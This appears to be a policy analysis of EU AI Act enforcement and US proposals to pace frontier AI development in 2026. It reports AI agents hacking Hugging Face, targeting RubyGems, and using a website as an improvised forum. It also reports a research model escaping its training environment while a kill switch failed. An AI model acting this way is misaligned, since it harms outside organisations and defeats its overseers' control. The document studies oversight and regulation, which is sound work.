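The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti* reported that about 30 companies had to answer questions on safety, transparency and copyright.

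The office also opened channels for complaints and for confidential reports from employees, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can use a separate channel to report its developer. Because they use the models every day, they could notice some failures sooner than officials, but they could not tell if a lab had skipped a test in private.

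Outside reports have already proved important. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

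OpenAI had reported the hack of Hugging Face, but not another incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. So the AI Office received a formal report on one of the three incidents. The company may not have broken the law, because the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without making clear how serious they must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This ambiguity makes reporting easiest to avoid when a company most wants to stay silent.

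The Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests led to closer scrutiny. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies test models in environments the models can't escape.

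On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine or a restriction on either company under these rules.

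Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. If he is right, the chance that developers who break the rules are caught will depend as much on the office's budget as on the law.

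### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The investigations could fail if the Act does not cover models that escape from a test environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and neither company planned for its models to attack outsiders.

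The Commission answers that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This argument is strong when the company later sells the model. If the duties began only at release, the company could ignore the risks throughout development and begin its assessment that day, when safeguards might be harder to add.

It is less convincing for a model that the developer never releases. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally doesn't apply to a model used only inside a company, unless the model is essential to providing a product or service or affects people's rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of models that count as being on the market also include some that companies use for internal processes.

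These exceptions could matter in OpenAI's case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face hack. The Commission could argue that the model affected the rights of people outside the company, or that OpenAI needed it to build commercial products. OpenAI could reply that the model was for research and that no customer ever used it.

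Before these incidents, the memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had set out four ways to read the Act as covering internal models, along with the objections, including a separate exemption for scientific research. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was still no clear consensus. He sees the Act as product legislation built around putting things on the market, which makes it awkward to apply to a product that is not for sale.

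Whether the Act covers unreleased models matters a great deal for the race, because a lab can gain a lead by using such a model to speed up its own research. The race in Gan's model begins in roughly this way. If the Act doesn't cover these models, it makes it more expensive to sell a model in Europe but not to race. It might also encourage labs to keep their best models to themselves for longer.

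### Slower in Europe, or slower everywhere?

Several companies have argued that the rules will hold back Europe. When Google agreed to sign the code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI there. Kaplan made a similar argument on behalf of Meta. The strongest version of this argument is that European businesses will get new models later while the race in the United States and China continues at the same speed.

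This could happen because a company can release a model elsewhere first and complete its European assessment later. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude use in the EU from their contracts. Doing so costs them European revenue but doesn't delay their research.

The evidence that developers have left the EU or withheld models from it on a large scale because of regulation is weak. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold its next model that could handle both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation. But this was before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about using Europeans' data for training. Most of the leading American labs later signed the code, which would make little sense if they planned to leave. They already do much of the required testing, so complying probably adds little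 to their costs. The same work would be a greater burden for a smaller developer without a safety team.

The effect of the European rules on the race outside Europe depends on whether a company treats the European assessment as part of making the model or as a formality before selling it in one region. A safety test doesn't have to be repeated for each country. If a lab releases its models everywhere on the same day, a test it must finish for Europe delays the release everywhere, and the resulting safeguards may protect people outside Europe too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations of frontier developers around the world. But a lab under pressure from its rivals has a reason to release its models in Europe separately. Gori told Soares that the pressure to move quickly remains strong.

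OpenAI's models targeted RubyGems in May 2026 and hacked Hugging Face in July, when the Act's duties were in force but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Duties without penalties did not prevent these incidents, but we can't tell from them whether penalties would have.

Pandit suggests that regulators could require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it has solved its safety problems. Such an order would have effects outside Europe, because companies don't develop separate models for each market. But if the Commission can't regulate testing before release, it could issue the order only after the most dangerous experiments were over.

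## Proposals for laws that limit the pace of AI development

European and state laws slow companies only indirectly, by giving them more to do before a release. In 2026, people at the leading labs began asking for pacing, their term for deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. OpenAI and Anthropic tried voluntary versions in the second half of the year, and Congress received a bill that would give the federal government more control over frontier models.

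### From a staff letter to Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

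The labs gave up little by signing the letter, because they were endorsing only the ability to slow down later. OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, becoming the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

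By September, executives were discussing a near-term slowdown. Pachocki said labs might have to slow development because automated research was advancing while monitoring was becoming less reliable (Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

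On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face hack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

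He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers need to study. He argues that an extra year or two of work on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

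Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one. Musk's endorsement is only weak evidence against that prediction, because it did not oblige him to do anything.

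### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. The company said its concern came from the Hugging Face hack and from early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward (2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

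OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese business daily 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI abandoned that training run and said it might pause again.

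Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation.

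The pauses show that a lab in a close race can stop without an order from a regulator. But OpenAI gave up little by pausing. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a twentieth of the 18-month race in Gan's model, and ChatGPT stayed on sale during the second one. Both followed failures that OpenAI would have had to fix anyway. A lab that has just lost control of a model has stronger reasons to pause than one whose tests have given ambiguous results.

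### Evaluators inside the lab

In September, Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei wants embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He named METR, an independent evaluation group, as an example. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

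State and European law largely leave open the problem of how to detect a skipped test on an unreleased model. An outside evaluator with daily access to the lab might notice one. Amodei compares the arrangement with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Unlike a bank, however, a lab that invites evaluators voluntarily can withdraw their access.

Evaluators at one lab also give that lab little assurance that its competitors are being careful. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals depends on evidence about those rivals, so Anthropic needs them to admit evaluators too. This is one reason Amodei wants governments to require labs to admit evaluators.

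### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law built on five principles. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes and assesses the main provisions:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. This would settle for American law the question that troubles the European Commission, whether duties apply before a model goes on sale.
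2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described. Under the White House accord, an auditor need only check that controls work as the company intended.
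4. After developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait might start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. The government would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reached them without matching improvements in safety and security.

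Assessments, tests and evaluators mainly make it more likely that someone will catch a careless lab. The wait and the thresholds reduce what a lab can gain by hurrying. The wait restricts the use of a model for AI research, but doesn't by itself stop the company from selling the model.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may still use it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 staff into alignment, security and safeguards.

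These measures don't bind anyone else. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap, according to Constantin. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already promised that concrete policy proposals for pacing would come "soon" and said that governments should take steps that "shift incentives".

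### Why a shared wait costs less than waiting alone

An example with invented figures shows how a shared delay changes a lab's decision. Two labs each have an even chance of winning a race for a prize worth $100 billion. Waiting 90 days costs a lab $2 billion in delayed revenue. If only one lab waits, its chance of winning also drops to 30 per cent, which costs it another $20 billion on average. If both wait, the odds stay even and each loses only the $2 billion.

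A lab that values the extra safety at $5 billion would therefore refuse to wait alone but would welcome a law that made both labs wait, and might even lobby for one. This means a company can sincerely ask for a law requiring something it declines to do voluntarily.

Labs would still have an incentive to break the law. If one lab waits, the other can gain $22 billion by secretly deploying its new model immediately. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $44 billion to make this unprofitable, ignoring any value the lab places on safety.

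A delay would work better as a penalty. Suppose a lab skips a 60-day wait, and an agency that catches it delays it until it is 120 days behind a lab that obeyed. Skipping the wait then gains time on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. The sanctions in Han and colleagues' race model similarly slow cheaters down. Embedded evaluators could plausibly catch at least one in three violations, because they would see which models the researchers were using.

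They would still face hard judgements about what counts as safety work and what counts as a significant advance. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so a lab could describe capability work as safety work during the wait. It could also release a series of small improvements and claim that none was a significant advance.

### How much time would it buy?

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied the 18 months in Gan's model. He used the group's own model to estimate how far each measure would postpone two milestones:

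| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These are medians from wide distributions. The estimate for the legal wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

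Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, so they recover most of the lost time. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). They can both be right, because Amodei is talking about the company's position in the race. If so, Anthropic chose a delay that sets it back considerably but postpones the danger very little.

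Investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh cites a rise of about 8 per cent in early trading. One morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

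A legal limit must also be based on something measurable. Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but said loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that a lab could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

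Lifland would rather limit the computing power that labs spend on AI research, as in the common rule that Gan modelled. Officials can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up with capability. But such a limit would restrict even a lab with excellent safeguards. Amodei's thresholds would reward that lab for being careful by letting it continue.

### The FRONTIER Act

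The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main bill with a published text. It predates Amodei's essays and relies mostly on disclosure and inspection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislation (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

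The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both must also have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. These requirements resemble the Illinois law's, but the Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Companies would have to report within 72 hours any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The bill would therefore probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which California's law may not have covered.

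Independent verification organisations, which the department would license, would also check very large developers. A verifier would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own rules. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier might accept a serious danger if the expected benefits were large enough.

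The verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to lack adequate precautions. The verifier would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the company failed to carry out. Bova and colleagues' "vigilant incentives" rest on the same idea, that a regulator should lose something when it misses a danger.

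A company that breaks the transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A breach lasting an entire 18-month race could therefore bring fines of about $548 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. By the pledge model's ratio, a $548 million fine would deter cheating in a race for a prize of up to about $3.3 billion if the fine were certain to be imposed. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the rules too, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

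The bill has two weaknesses as a response to a fast race. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill might miss more of the most capable models as training methods become more efficient. The timetable is also slow. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and once the first suitable verifier was licensed, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, verification might not begin until July 2028. An 18-month race that started in December 2026 would have ended a month earlier.

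### Anthropic's draft and the question of state laws

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The two proposals differ most on who may evaluate a model and when the government may intervene:

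| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent annual auditors, plus licensed verifiers for very large developers | Evaluators who need no licence |
| When the government may block a model | The commerce secretary may suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| State laws | One national standard, according to the sponsors | Overrides some state laws |
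| Status | In committee since 23 July | Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws |

The description of the FRONTIER Act's emergency power comes from PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*. If the government had to go to court to use the power, a lab could finish a training run or release a model before the court ruled, but a judge would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish a lab for political reasons.

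Anthropic's position has changed more than once. In its June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wanted the government to be able to block or deter models that posed a "significant risk" of catastrophe, which is an easier test to meet than imminent risk. Amodei's November principles returned to a broad power to block models and added licensed evaluators. A legislator who wants to know what Anthropic will support has reason to read the text it circulates as well as its chief executive's essays.

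Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, may be the most valuable part of any bill for the companies. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard". The sponsors' June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

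A single federal standard would spare companies the cost of following several sets of rules. But if preemption replaced the Illinois audit with a weaker requirement, it would increase the reward for cutting corners. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would accept preemption only for the specific matters a federal law covers.

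The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action in September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have a different balance of power after the November elections.

### Would pacing protect the largest labs?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares the plan to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs can't enter the market. Trent says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

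The concern is reasonable, because a rule with a fixed cost hurts small companies more. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a lab with $5 billion in revenue loses 1 per cent of it and one with $100 million loses half. Developers that publish their model weights can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so officials might hold them to a higher standard before release.

The FRONTIER Act partly answers this by exempting most small companies from its main duties. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years is not small, and the licensed verifiers would deal only with companies ten times that size. Amodei's waiting period might even favour smaller rivals. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so if a law used the same test, a lab that was only catching up wouldn't have to wait.

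The companies' motives don't settle whether a proposal is regulatory capture. In the earlier example, both labs gain from a shared wait because each gets the extra safety without falling behind. A better test is whether the largest labs accept provisions that hurt them, such as strict evaluators and unlimited liability. By that test, Anthropic's October draft deserved more suspicion than Amodei's November principles.

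### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to develop products more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

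Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Without that support, each company can still slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and publish what it is doing. Pachocki proposes that labs adopt the common limits individually. This is legally safer than a contract, but a plaintiff could still argue that the labs had reached an understanding.

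The antitrust objection is much stronger against voluntary pacing than against binding limits. If Congress imposed a 60-day wait, companies could comply without making an agreement with one another. Congress could also grant a narrow antitrust exemption for safety standards, with an official at the meetings to stop companies from discussing prices or dividing up customers.

### Would Chinese developers catch up?

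If only American labs slow down, Chinese labs may close the gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. According to Parekh, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

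A legal wait that delayed automated research by two months would use up most of the lead if the shortest of these estimates is right. Longer delays, such as the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, would exceed all of the estimates.

However, the gap in released models may be a poor guide to what would happen. Training very capable AI and running many copies of it as researchers both take enormous computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that Chinese labs would find it harder to lead than to follow closely. Followers also benefit from copying. Anthropic has complained of "industrial-scale distillation", in which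 a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Where this happens, slowing the leader also slows its followers.

Amodei wants to pair a slower pace of AI development with tighter export controls on chips, to protect the American lead while labs give up some of it by slowing down. China might respond to the controls by investing more in its own chips, and it would have less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

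The United States and China have begun talks but have not agreed to limit the pace of AI development. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The incident channel might still be useful, since both sides would have to agree on what to report before they could verify anything more ambitious.

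### The case for stopping

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers with someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 would not be enough and writes, "You need to stop the car!" In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he writes that Amodei's offer is closer to slowing to 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

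Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks getting the risk very low would require slowing down for many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't slow down for that long alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

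This plan accounts for the incentives of states, but its weak point is verification. China and the United States would each have to be confident that the other's labs weren't continuing development in secret. Embedded evaluators might work inside a company that has to obey its government, but a state can refuse them entry. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how long the technical work on safety will take, which nobody can reliably estimate.

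### The cost of waiting

Other critics think any slowdown does harm, and their best argument comes from Amodei's own essay. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The disagreement depends on how much a waiting period would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a waiting period that delayed this benefit by two months would lead to about a million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion deaths, so the wait would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000.

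People should oppose the wait if they think the risk of catastrophe is negligible, or that two months of extra research would do nothing to reduce it. But even a 1 per cent risk would justify the wait if the research removed an eightieth of that risk. The estimate of a million deaths is probably too high for the waiting period, because hospitals and drug companies could use a new model while AI researchers waited. The estimate is more relevant to a full pause, which could delay the model itself for years.
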